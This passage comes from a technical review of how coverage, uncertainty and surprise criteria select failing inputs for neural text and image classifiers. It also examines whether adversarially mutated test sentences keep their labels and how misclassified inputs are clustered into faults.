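Distances to training examples look more promising. The BERT model for DBPedia misclassifies about 680 of the 70,000 ordinary test entries. The average rank of these failures is about 6,500 with DeepGini and about 3,100 with DuFP. DATIS, which also uses nearby training examples, did as well as DuFP on this test set. Some failures that DeepGini ranks late must therefore have unusual neighbours in the training data. These results may not hold for other distance-based methods, because Hu and colleagues found that DSA, which also uses distances to training examples,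 detected confident failures only at the rate of chance.

APFD over a whole test set can't show whether coverage finds failures the model is confident about, because failures with uncertain predictions dominate the score. A more direct test would keep only the texts the model classifies with a probability above 0.95 and rank those by coverage or surprise. If the model is wrong on 2% of them, a random selection of 500 would contain about ten failures, and a useful criterion would have to find clearly more than that in a selection of the same size. The test should also include label-preserving noise as a control.

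### Uncertainty ranking on language models

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* is the widest recent test on language models. It covers 17 models fine-tuned to classify program code, from CodeBERT to the 7-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA, all small or old by 2026 standards. The study compares uncertainty with surprise but includes no coverage criteria.

In each run, a method selected 200 pieces of code, and the study counted how many the model had misclassified. The table gives results for DeepEST, a strategy that favours high-scoring inputs but also picks some at random.

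| Task | Random selection | DeepGini | Top probability | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise code with the same function | 41 | 71 | 76 | 88 |
| Find security vulnerabilities | about 77 | 95 | 95 | 75 |
| Identify maintenance problems | 80 | 103 | 102 | 119 |

(The random figure for vulnerabilities follows from the models' average accuracy.)

Uncertainty beat random selection on all three tasks. DSA found the most failures on two of them but was no better than random on vulnerabilities. Its results on the first task varied greatly among the three models, so it is less dependable than its average suggests.

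The maintenance task may put the uncertainty scores at a disadvantage. Seven of its nine models can assign several labels to the same code, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If such a model is almost certain that no label applies, every probability is close to 0. DeepGini is then close to 1 and the top probability is very low, so a confident answer counts as highly uncertain on both scores. A fairer score would measure how close each label's probability is to 0.5.

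All of these tests involve classification. The study of code models leaves generated answers to future work because the scores do not apply to them directly. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that more elaborate methods, such as Bayesian and ensemble methods, do not transfer easily to large language models because they have so many parameters. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, would require 200 runs per prompt at Weiss and Tonella's setting.

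## Finding misclassified inputs from a recurrent network's sequence of states

DeepGini and similar scores use only a model's final output probabilities. A recurrent network also has a state after every word, and these states might contain signs of an error that are no longer visible at the last step. DeepStellar's and testRNN's criteria summarise the states over a whole test suite, but a tester can also use the states from one input to judge whether the network misclassified it.

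### A prediction after every word

A recurrent classifier normally applies its final layer only to the last state. A tester can apply the same layer to each earlier state:

pₜ = softmax(V hₜ + c)

V and c are the final layer's parameters, and pₜ is what the network would have predicted if the text had ended at word t. The table gives an invented example of two short reviews, with the probability of "positive" after each word.

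| Review | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great cast, lovely music, dreadful script" | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| "Script gives cast little to do" | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The network labels both reviews negative with a probability of 0.60, so every uncertainty score is the same for both. But in the first review the label flips at "dreadful", one of five possible changes, so the score is 0.2. In the second the label never changes, so the score is 0. Adding up the step sizes separates the reviews further, giving 0.61 for the first and 0.07 for the second.

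DeepState, a 2022 test selection tool for recurrent networks, looks for likely failures by tracking changes in the network's state. The DeepState paper reports that the tool beat coverage-based selection on images and text. This result shows little, because neuron coverage often ranks failures worse than random order does. A stronger test would compare selection by the top probability alone with selection that also uses the state history.

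A score based on flips in the prediction may not always identify misclassified inputs, because a good model should sometimes change its prediction partway through. In "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the prediction should change at the end. A model that ignores the second half would stay negative throughout, so the score would rate its wrong answer as safe and the correct answer as suspicious. The early predictions may also be unreliable, since the final layer was trained to interpret only last states.

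*DeepSeer* (2023), a tool for explaining and debugging recurrent networks, avoids the second problem by grouping similar states and colouring each group by the final predictions for the inputs that pass through it. A group is red if most of the reviews that pass through it are eventually classified as negative. A developer can then follow a review from group to group as the network processes more words, without applying the final layer to an unfinished sentence.

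### DeepCover's state machine

Golshanrad and Faghih also group states, but use the groups both to define coverage and to predict errors. In their tool, DeepCover, each k-means cluster of training states becomes one state of a much simpler machine. If a test input reaches a point too far from the clusters at the edge, DeepCover creates a new cluster.

The networks are an LSTM, a GRU and a simple recurrent network, each with a recurrent layer of 64 units, which is tiny by 2026 standards. They classify MNIST digits and one-second recordings of eight spoken commands, but not text. The simple network did poorly on speech, so the speech results cover only the LSTM and the GRU.

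Golshanrad and Faghih choose the number of clusters using the score purity¹⁰ × richness, which heavily penalises clusters that mix labels. Purity is the share of inputs whose predicted label is the most common one in the cluster where they end. Richness is the average number of inputs that end in a cluster, leaving out clusters where none do. The table compares their clusters with DeepStellar's grid on the LSTMs.

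| Task | Method | Clusters or cells | Purity | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Grid | 655 | 76% | 163 |
| Digits | Clusters | 25 | 93% | 2,500 |
| Speech | Grid | 187,660 | 99% | 1.4 |
| Speech | Clusters | 25 | 93% | 256 |

On digits, 25 clusters separate the predicted labels better than 655 grid cells do. The grid's 99% purity on speech is weak evidence of good separation, because a cell with only one input is always pure. Purity also doesn't measure errors, since it uses the network's predicted labels, whether or not they are correct.

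### Coverage of the places where inputs end

DeepCover's six coverage criteria use only the cluster where an input ends. Suppose a sentiment model has five clusters, A to E. In training, 80 reviews ended in A, and the model predicted positive for all of them. Another 20 ended in B, where it predicted negative for 15 and positive for five. A further 20 ended in C, all predicted negative. Reviews passed through D and E, but none ended there. A test suite has three reviews. The model predicts positive for one that ends in A and one that ends in B, and negative for one that ends in D.

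| Criterion | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| New final state | Share of clusters without a training ending where a test input ends | 1/2 = 50% |
| Out-of-boundary final state | Number of newly created clusters where a test input ends | 0 |
| Basic final state | Share of clusters with a training ending where a test input ends | 2/3 = 67% |
| Basic label and final state | Share of the training data's label–cluster pairs that the suite repeats | 2/4 = 50% |
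| Weighted basic label and final state | The same, with each pair weighted by its number of training inputs | 85/120 = 71% |
| Weighted label and final state | Sum of 1 / (training inputs with the pair + 1) over the suite's pairs | 1/81 + 1/6 + 1 = 1.18 |

The review that ends in D contributes most to the last figure, because no training review ended there. The first two criteria also favor unfamiliar endings, while the other three favor familiar ones. None of them depends on the states before the last one, so two reviews that end in the same cluster with the same label count as one, even if the prediction for one of them flipped several times before the end.

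### The test of DeepCover's criteria

To evaluate the criteria, Golshanrad and Faghih generated 1,000 test suites of 1,000 inputs each. They rotated and zoomed the digit images, and changed the speed and pitch of the recordings or added noise. For each suite, they calculated the network's accuracy both on all the inputs and on only those that reached the areas a criterion defines. For new final state coverage, these are the inputs that end in a cluster where no training input ended.

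This gives two lists of 1,000 accuracies for each criterion. A criterion passes if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds a significant difference between the two lists. Each criterion had ten trials, six on digits and four on speech, using state machines from both DeepCover and DeepStellar.

| Criterion | Origin | Passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| New final state | DeepCover | 10 |
| Basic label and final state | DeepCover | 10 |
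| Weighted basic label and final state | DeepCover | 10 |
| Out-of-boundary final state | DeepCover | 9 |
| Basic final state | DeepCover | 6 |
| Weighted label and final state | DeepCover | 4 |
| Basic transition | DeepStellar | 10 |
| Weighted transition | DeepStellar | 10 |
| State boundary | DeepStellar | 9 |
| Basic state | DeepStellar | 5 |
| Weighted state | DeepStellar | 2 |

Both of DeepStellar's transition criteria passed every trial, so the new criteria have no clear advantage here. Golshanrad and Faghih count basic final state coverage among the consistently successful criteria, although it failed four of the ten trials.

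More importantly, the test does not use the coverage figures. Suppose every suite covers half of the new final states, and the network is 70% accurate on inputs that reach those states and 95% accurate on the rest. The results would easily meet the criterion, yet all 1,000 suites would have the same coverage, so a tester could not use coverage to tell which suite finds more failures.

A pass also doesn't show the direction of the difference. The network may well be more accurate than average on inputs that end in familiar clusters with familiar labels, so a criterion that favors such inputs could pass because it leads testers away from failures.

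Even a random subset could pass, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to differences in spread even when the averages are the same. If a network is 90% accurate, its accuracy on 1,000 inputs typically varies by about one percentage point from suite to suite, while its accuracy on 50 inputs picked at random from each suite varies by about four. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions would then be about 0.3, and with lists of 1,000 values a gap of 0.06 is already significant. Criteria that only a few inputs satisfy can therefore pass easily. A fair control would compare each subset with a random subset of the same size.

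Golshanrad and Faghih describe their result as statistical proof of a relationship between the changing value of the criteria and the error rate, but they do not report a correlation between coverage and accuracy. They could have calculated one, because they measured both for each of the 1,000 suites. The suites are all the same size, so the correlation would not have been confounded by suite size, as early work on image models was.

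### Predicting errors while the model runs

DeepCover's second experiment gives better evidence that the states are informative. Golshanrad and Faghih trained a decision tree to estimate, for each input, the probability that the network's answer is wrong. The tree uses six features:

- Final state share rate is the share of training inputs ending in the same cluster that received the same predicted label.
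- Count at final state is the number of those inputs with the same label.
- New transitions counts the moves between clusters that never occurred in training.
- New states counts the newly created clusters that the input visits.
- Trace probability multiplies together the training frequencies of all the moves.
- Transitions probability mean averages those frequencies.

Suppose 100 training images end in one cluster, 90 labelled "3" and 10 labelled "5". A new image that ends there has a share rate of 0.90 if it receives the label "3" and 0.10 if it receives the label "5". The tree can use the low rate as evidence that the label "5" is wrong.

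The table gives the tree's AUROC for telling failing inputs from correct ones.

| Network | Features from DeepStellar's grid | Features from DeepCover's clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, LSTM | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Digits, GRU | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Digits, simple recurrent | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Speech, LSTM | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Speech, GRU | 0.87 | 0.93 |

All ten results are well above chance, and the clusters beat the grid every time. But most of the information comes from where the input ends. The share rate accounts for 78% of the tree's feature importance and the count at the final state for another 13%. The four features that describe the route account for only 9%, and the two that record new states or transitions make up 6 of those 9 points. (Importance figures can understate a feature that overlaps with a stronger one, so the route may be more informative than this suggests.)

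The network computes its output probabilities from the last state, so features of the last cluster may largely repeat the information in those probabilities. A low share rate means that similar states usually led to a different label, so the input probably lies near the boundary between two labels. The top probability measures nearly the same thing without clustering or a tree trained on examples of the network's errors. Golshanrad and Faghih acknowledge that these examples are hard to collect in practice, but they do not compare the tree with an uncertainty score.

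If 5% of inputs fail, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to an APFD of roughly 90%. In Weiss and Tonella's study, DeepGini's APFD on ordinary images ranged from 71% to 98%. Their models were different, so this comparison cannot show which method is better, but a simple score might match the tree's result.

### Why informative states do not make coverage informative

The error-prediction experiment supports the claim that a recurrent network's internal states carry information about its errors. The accuracy comparison supports at most the same claim, by suggesting that some regions of the state space are riskier than others. Neither result supports the claim that a test suite covering a larger share of the states will contain more failures.

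Clusters can be very useful for finding failures even when test suites with higher coverage don't contain more of them. Suppose a network has ten clusters and gets 40% of the inputs that end in cluster D wrong, but only 5% of those that end elsewhere. A suite of 100 inputs that reaches all ten clusters, with only one input in D, has 100% coverage and should contain about five failures. A suite with all 100 inputs in D has 10% coverage and should contain about 40 failures.

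Coverage counts each cluster once, regardless of how risky it is or how many inputs fall in it. A ranking based on risk would repeatedly direct the tester to cluster D, leaving fewer tests for other clusters.

### Coverage and uncertainty on the same recurrent networks

Few studies compare coverage with uncertainty on a recurrent network that processes text. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 26 papers on test selection, of which 23 used images and only two used text. It also applies 15 selection methods to 13 models, including an LSTM and a GRU that classify IMDB film reviews. These two networks each have about 0.7 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

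Each method selected sets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 reviews from the 25,000 test reviews. The table gives the average number of misclassified reviews per set, which can be at most 125.

| Method | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 18.00 | 24.50 |
| Neuron coverage | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| KMNC | 25.25 | 22.25 |
| Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) | 11.75 | 9.00 |
| DeepReduce | 43.75 | 49.50 |
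| DeepGini or entropy | 63.50 | 59.75 |
| Distance-based surprise (DSA) | 124.00 | 116.25 |

DeepGini found at least twice as many failures as KMNC on both networks. KMNC did somewhat better than random selection on the LSTM and slightly worse on the GRU. Neuron coverage found almost none, far fewer than random selection, because the reviews it selected were mostly ones that the networks classify correctly. Weiss and Tonella saw the same pattern on a transformer.

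DeepReduce has the best result of the methods here that use coverage. It looks for a small suite with the same neuron coverage as the full test set, then adjusts the selection to match the full set's distribution. It found about twice as many failures as random selection on both networks. Since neuron coverage alone found fewer failures than random selection, the gain probably comes from another part of the method.

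With two labels, DeepGini selects the reviews whose predicted probabilities are closest to 0.5. If those probabilities are reliable, about half of the selected reviews will be misclassified. DeepGini's results are close to this limit, as the LSTM misclassified 51% of the reviews selected for it and the GRU misclassified 48%. To do much better, a method has to find reviews that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

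DSA appears to do that, with failure rates of 99% and 93%, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for finding faults in classifiers. The result is hard to accept as it stands because, if 99% of the selected answers are wrong and there are only two labels, a developer could correct nearly all of them by reversing every label, without reading any reviews. Weiss and Tonella also found that DSA was worse than DeepGini at ranking failures in the same kind of reviews.

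One possible explanation is a leak of the correct labels. DSA should compare an input with training examples of the class that the model predicts. If a program used the correct class instead, a misclassified review would lie far from that class and close to the other, and so get a very high score. Researchers should check the calculation for this leak before concluding that DSA finds confident failures in recurrent networks.

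The 15 methods do not include DeepStellar's, testRNN's or DeepCover's criteria. The poor results therefore apply to neuron-level coverage on recurrent networks, and criteria designed for sequences of states could do better or worse. Zhang and colleagues used the corrupted and adversarial reviews only on a transformer, so those tests provide no evidence about recurrent networks.

They also tested whether accuracy on the selected reviews matches accuracy on the full test set. On the GRU, the estimate from random selection was off by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for KMNC, 18.7 for neuron coverage and 28.1 for DeepGini. A method that seeks out failures, such as DeepGini, will underestimate accuracy. A developer who relied on neuron coverage would instead think the network much more accurate than it is.

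Selecting reviews for retraining by coverage or uncertainty did not beat selecting them at random. Adding the selected reviews to the training data lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 1.0 points with random selection, 1.6 with DeepGini, 1.6 with KMNC and 1.9 with neuron coverage. The GRU's accuracy rose by 4.9 points with random selection and by 4.4 to 4.5 with the other three methods. The change in accuracy depended far more on the network than on the selection method.

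## Whether generated test sentences are natural and correctly labelled

When a program counts the failures among mutated texts, it assumes that each mutant keeps the correct label of its seed.

Take an invented film review, "A cheap thriller that never gets dull", which is positive. Suppose a model classifies it correctly but answers "negative" for each of these mutants:

| Change | Mutant | Is the model wrong? |
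|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | "A cheap thriller that never gets blunt" | Probably, but "blunt" means "dull" only for things like knives, and hardly anyone would write this |
| Word deletion | "A cheap thriller that gets dull" | No, because the review is now negative |
| Typo | "A cheap thriller that nevr gets dull" | Yes, because readers still understand it and real users make such typos |

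A program would count three failures, but only the typo reveals a clear mistake that matters to users. The deletion causes a false alarm, a reported failure where the model is right. Each mutant changes one of the seven words, so a limit on the share of words changed would not separate them.

Deletion can also hide a failure. If the model still answers "positive" after the word "never" is deleted from the sentence, it is wrong, but the program records a pass.

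### Coverage and realism on image models

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising coverage makes inputs less realistic. They used six image classifiers and two driving models, all small or old by 2026 standards. They took two standard attacks and added a term that rewards even activity across a layer, so that more neurons pass the activation threshold. A weight, λ, sets how much this term counts relative to the attack's other objectives.

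They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images and correlated neuron coverage with three properties. Each property has 64 results across different models, attacks and thresholds.

| Property | Measure | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Share of images that the model gets wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism | Two automatic scores, Inception Score and FID | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
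| Balance of outputs | How evenly the predictions spread over the labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

According to the abstract, higher coverage leads to fewer defects. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest weight. However, putting more weight on any other goal leaves less for fooling the model. For seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, the average correlation between coverage and failures was between −0.08 and 0.10. These results are better evidence that coverage and failures have no consistent relationship than that higher coverage reduces failures.

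The evidence on realism is stronger. FID compares a set of images with the originals using the internal features of another image classifier, and a lower score means more realistic images. On average, FID rose with coverage for both attacks at every threshold, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.53. In one pair of suites, the first had 29% coverage and an FID of 0.10, and the second had 33% coverage and an FID of 2.96. But no people rated the images, and adding any other goal to the attacks might also have made them distort the images more.

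An attack can raise coverage without testing more of the model's behaviour. In an experiment on how balanced a model's outputs are, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 300 correctly classified digits, 30 of each kind, and used an attack to raise coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, the model classified 45% of the images as "8", a digit whose ordinary images already activate an unusually large number of neurons.

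They also examined driving images from two earlier coverage-guided tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest. Many were completely white but still had the original steering angle as their label. As with the deleted "never", the change had removed the information the label depends on.

### Human ratings of altered sentences

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that most attacks fooled the text classifiers, but that the language was often unnatural and the original label often no longer fitted. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) studied two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler against BERT and GeneticAttack against an LSTM.

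Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and asked ten online workers whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They required an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. They warn that asking whether two sentences are "similar" gives more favourable results, because people tend to say yes when most of the words are the same.

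An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural in "a grates, lanky flick". Workers judged whether individual film-review sentences were real or computer-altered. They called 81% of the originals real, but only 43% of TextFooler's versions.

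Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's rules stricter. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. They also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between the vectors of the original and altered sentences, and allowed no new errors detected by the grammar checker. They chose the similarity thresholds using workers' ratings.

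| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Strict rules also reject some good mutants, so the drop of 71 to 88 points does not show that nearly all the original successes were false alarms. A poor search method isn't the main reason for the drop. GeneticAttack's search used about 160 times as many queries under the same rules, but raised success on the film-review sentences only from 10.6% to 12.0%. The rule on word vectors, which is meant to preserve meaning, lowered success much more than the grammar check did. Success on those sentences was 52.9% without the word-vector rule and 11.6%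 without the grammar check.

Some of the remaining failures are clearly genuine. BERT rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films". Under the original rules, TextFooler turned "always watchable yet hardly memorable" into "always watchable yet just memorable", which changed BERT's answer from negative to positive, but a reader could reasonably agree with the new answer.

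### The share of false alarms

Morris and colleagues asked workers about meaning but not about the correct label, so their ratings do not give a false-alarm rate. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), a different group from the developers of testRNN, measured this rate in *AEON*. They used four techniques, including CheckList, to generate 8,000 tests for BERT models on sentiment, inference and question-pair tasks. The models' answers differed from the expected label on 3,262 of them.

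They sampled 500 of these reported errors and had three people label each text and rate its meaning and fluency. The ratings gave these results:

- 44% were false alarms, because the label most people chose differed from the one the test assumed.
- 71% did not preserve the meaning of the original.
- 57% were unnatural.
- Only 15% both preserved the meaning and read naturally.

The abstract describes the 44% as a share of all generated tests, but the sample contained only reported errors. If the sample is typical, about 1,435 of the 3,262 reported errors were false alarms and 1,827 were genuine.

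In at least 27% of the sample, the sentence's meaning changed but its label was still correct. Whether a label stays correct after such a change depends on the task. Replacing "at home" with "at cinema" in a sentence about watching a film doesn't affect its sentiment. But if the task is to decide whether the sentence entails or contradicts "I went out for the movie", the correct label changes from contradiction to entailment.

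AEON is also the name of their tool for filtering out bad tests automatically. It calculates two scores:

- Meaning = 0.1 × lowest patch similarity + 0.2 × average patch similarity + 0.7 × similarity of the whole texts.
- Fluency = 0.6 × lowest word probability + 0.4 × average word probability.

A patch is a changed word with the two words on either side. Comparing patches helps because changing a single word has little effect on the similarity of two long texts. The surrounding words also help with cases such as "100% charged" becoming "100% indicted", since "charged" and "indicted" are synonyms only in a legal sense. If the only patch has a similarity of 0.60 and the whole texts have 0.95, the meaning score is 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.665 = 0.845. This is below the sentiment threshold of 0.87, so AEON rejects the test.

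AEON scores a sentence's fluency by hiding each word in turn and using BERT to estimate how likely that word is in that position. The score is a weighted sum of the lowest and average probabilities. If these are 0.01 and 0.45, the score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.186, which is below the threshold of 0.21, so the filter discards the sentence. Typos and rare words also lower the score, so the filter may discard realistic tests.

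Filtering reduced the share of reported errors that were false from 44% to 26%, but Huang, He and colleagues do not report how many genuine failures the filter removed.

They also tested whether neuron coverage could identify bad tests. The table gives the average AUROC over the five datasets; random guessing would score 0.50. Top-k coverage here counts neurons that are among the most active quarter of their layer for the changed text but not for the original.

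| Score | Finding changed meaning | Finding unnatural text |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC) | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| AEON | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Coverage is nearly useless for finding unnatural text, but top-k coverage detects some changes in meaning, presumably because these changes activate different neurons. If so, coverage-guided generation, which keeps mutants that activate new neurons, may tend to keep those whose meaning, and perhaps correct label, has changed.

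### Checks by people and language models since 2025

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found a similar false-alarm rate on larger models. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now old. Most tests checked whether the answer stayed the same after a small change to the text. They examined 967 reported failures by hand and judged 38% to be false alarms. They sampled each kind of test equally, so the rate among all reported failures could differ.

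Changes to the text were the most common cause of false alarms. For example, one typo generator turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. The method of comparing answers caused other false alarms, for example when it counted two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers.

Repeating a test does not remove false alarms caused by a bad change to the text. When Cho and colleagues ran each failing test ten times in total, 46% of these false alarms failed every time, compared with 21% of genuine failures. This makes sense because a model that correctly understands the altered text should give the same answer each time, even though the test marks it as wrong.

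Some methods do much worse. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human raters judged that 7% of the altered texts they checked from a fact-checking task preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense, although the attack had done better on automatic measures. The attack removed some words and replaced others with a language model's suggestions, which fitted the sentence but could mean the opposite of the original word.

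Language models can produce better tests when they have more freedom to rewrite the text. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), four people compared 50 original texts from each of two datasets with their altered versions. They identified the expected label for 82% and 94% of the altered texts, compared with 84% and 97% of the originals, and rated the altered texts slightly more natural. Altered text can therefore be natural, but 100 pairs are a small sample.

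Other studies use language models as judges, which is cheaper than hiring people. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to assess film reviews altered by five attacks. Depending on the attack, 61–66% of the altered reviews passed the check on meaning and 28–38% passed the check on fluency.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared such a judge with two people on 150 examples. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is complete. On whether two texts had the same meaning, the judge's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.63. The judge was about as reliable as a person on this question, but people often disagree about it.

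### Which coverage experiments are exposed

The coverage experiments on text use many of the same kinds of change:

| Experiment | Changes to the text | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| testRNN | Synonyms; random insertion, swapping and deletion of words | Losing or adding a word such as "not" |
| RNN-Test | Replacement of a word or character, guided by the gradient | Text that makes no sense |
| LeCov | Replacement, deletion, insertion and swapping of words; added punctuation | A question with a new correct answer |
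| Ren and colleagues, noise comparison | Three attacks, including TextFooler | Replacements that change the meaning |
| Ren and colleagues, guided generation | Synonyms, changed tenses, repeated words | Wrong sense of a word; a tense that matters |
| MNCOVER | CheckList templates and small changes | Unsuitable words or names in a template |

Randomly deleting or inserting words is probably the riskiest method, because it ignores meaning. Replacing words with synonyms is safer only if the synonyms fit the context. Changing the tense usually preserves the sentiment of a review, but Cho and colleagues' catalogue of test rules lists it as changing the answer in question answering. Templates should be among the safest methods, since a person decides the label in advance. AEON's 44% covers CheckList and three other techniques together, so it is not an estimate for CheckList alone.

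These experiments count failures with automatic rules, without requiring a reader to confirm that the label is still correct. testRNN comes closest to measuring naturalness because it reports roughly what share of a review's words changed, but by that measure the three mutants of the thriller review are equally natural. Targeted mutation changed reviews less than random mutation did, but human ratings would be needed to find out whether the resulting reviews were also more natural.

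False alarms inflate every count, but they bias a comparison only if one method produces a larger share of them than the other. Ren and colleagues found 1,589 failures with random mutation and 2,045 with three coverage criteria combined. If 30% of the random-mutation failures were false alarms, about 1,112 would be genuine, and the coverage criteria would have no advantage if about 46% of their failures were false alarms.

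A difference that large could arise if changes accumulate only in the guided loop. If each change has a 90% chance of preserving the label, independently of the others, a sentence changed five times has only a 59% chance of keeping its label. The difference would be even larger if coverage guidance tends to select changes that alter meaning.

Wrong labels also affect the comparison of adversarial text with harmless noise. If altering a text changed its correct label, the model may have classified some of the adversarial texts correctly and misclassified some of the noisy ones. Each group may therefore contain texts that belong in the other, so the true effect of failure on coverage could be larger or smaller than the measured 0.3 points.

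Checking the labels would not cost much. Huang, He and colleagues paid people a total of £300 to assess 500 texts. A researcher could have people label 200 random failures from each of two methods without telling them which method produced which text. This would estimate each method's false-alarm rate to within about seven percentage points, accurate enough to detect a difference as large as that between 30% and 46%.

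## Whether coverage finds different faults or only more failures

Suppose two test suites of 500 film reviews each reveal failures in the same model, and a developer sorts the failures into groups by apparent cause:

| Cause | Failures in suite A | Failures in suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 30 | 4 |
| Sarcasm | 10 | 0 |
| Eight other causes | 0 | 21 |
| **Total failures** | **40** | **25** |
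| **Groups found** | **2** | **9** |

Suite A finds more failures than suite B, 40 to 25, but suite B finds more groups, 9 to 2. Together they find ten groups and share only one, negation, an overlap of 10%. A developer who has already run suite A would find eight new problems by running suite B, while running suite A after suite B would add only sarcasm.

A coverage criterion could therefore be worth using even if it finds fewer failures than an uncertainty score. Testing that claim requires grouping failures by cause. Counting distinct failing seeds, as the testRNN experiments did, is not enough, since two seeds can fail for the same reason.

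### Grouping misclassified images

Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number of faults by clustering misclassified inputs. Their data are all images: handwritten digits, clothing, small colour photographs and house numbers. The classifiers are small and old by 2026 standards. The method has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on both the training and the test images, and collect every image it gets wrong. The training failures give the clustering more examples to work with.
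2. Pass these images through VGG-16, a separate network trained on millions of labelled photographs, and record 512 of its internal values as features. Add the correct label and the wrong label that the classifier gave, which makes 514 features.
3. Compress the features to fewer dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. With 514 dimensions the points lie so far apart that dense regions are hard to find.
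4. Run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats each dense region as a cluster and everything in between as noise. Each cluster counts as one fault, and the noise is thrown away.
5. Repeat with more than 500 settings for each model and dataset, and keep the one with the best-separated clusters.

One of the two separation scores in the last step is the silhouette. A point's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. If a is 1 and b is 4, the silhouette is 0.75. The chosen settings had average silhouettes between 0.64 and 0.75.

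| Model and dataset | Failures, training and test | Clusters | Failures per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 9,270 | 85 | 109 |
| LeNet-1, digits | 11,296 | 137 | 82 |
| LeNet-4, clothing | 6,793 | 141 | 48 |
| 12-layer network, photographs | 2,880 | 187 | 15 |
| ResNet-20, photographs | 3,575 | 177 | 20 |
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 3,160 | 147 | 21 |

(The last column divides all failures by the number of clusters, without removing the noise.)

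The noise makes up 3% to 9% of the test failures. Rare faults are the most likely to be classed as noise, because a fault needs several similar failures to form a dense region. If a suite is good at finding rare faults, those faults would not be counted in its favor.

The method also depends on having many failures to cluster. This LeNet-5 gets 87.85% of the digits right, while the one in Chen and colleagues' study gets 98.68% right, so a developer with the better model would have only about a ninth as many failures.

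### Do the clusters behave like faults?

If all the images in a cluster fail for the same reason, retraining the model on some of them should also correct its predictions on the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on the ten largest clusters of each CIFAR-10 model. They retrained the model on its original training data plus 85% of one cluster, then measured its accuracy on the other 15% and on the remaining clusters. Accuracy on all these images was zero before retraining, because the clusters contained only images the model had misclassified.

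| Model | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 64.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

(The paper gives 66.64% for the first figure, but the ten results it lists average 64.64%.)

Retraining fixed more than twice as many failures inside the cluster as outside it, so the failures in a cluster do have something in common, but it is less clear that they share a cause. The clustering features include both the correct and the wrong label, so a cluster may consist largely of cats that the model misclassifies as dogs. Adding more cats labelled "cat" would help with such images even if the model misclassified them for several different reasons. A stricter control would retrain on cats mistaken for dogs from a different cluster.

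The 28–30% improvement on other clusters also needs a baseline, because retraining a network changes its answers on borderline images even without new data. Retraining on only the original training set would have shown how many failures disappear that way.

### Correlation with the number of clusters

Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and counted the clusters that each suite's failures fell into. They correlated this count with seven coverage criteria and with measures of how varied the images are.

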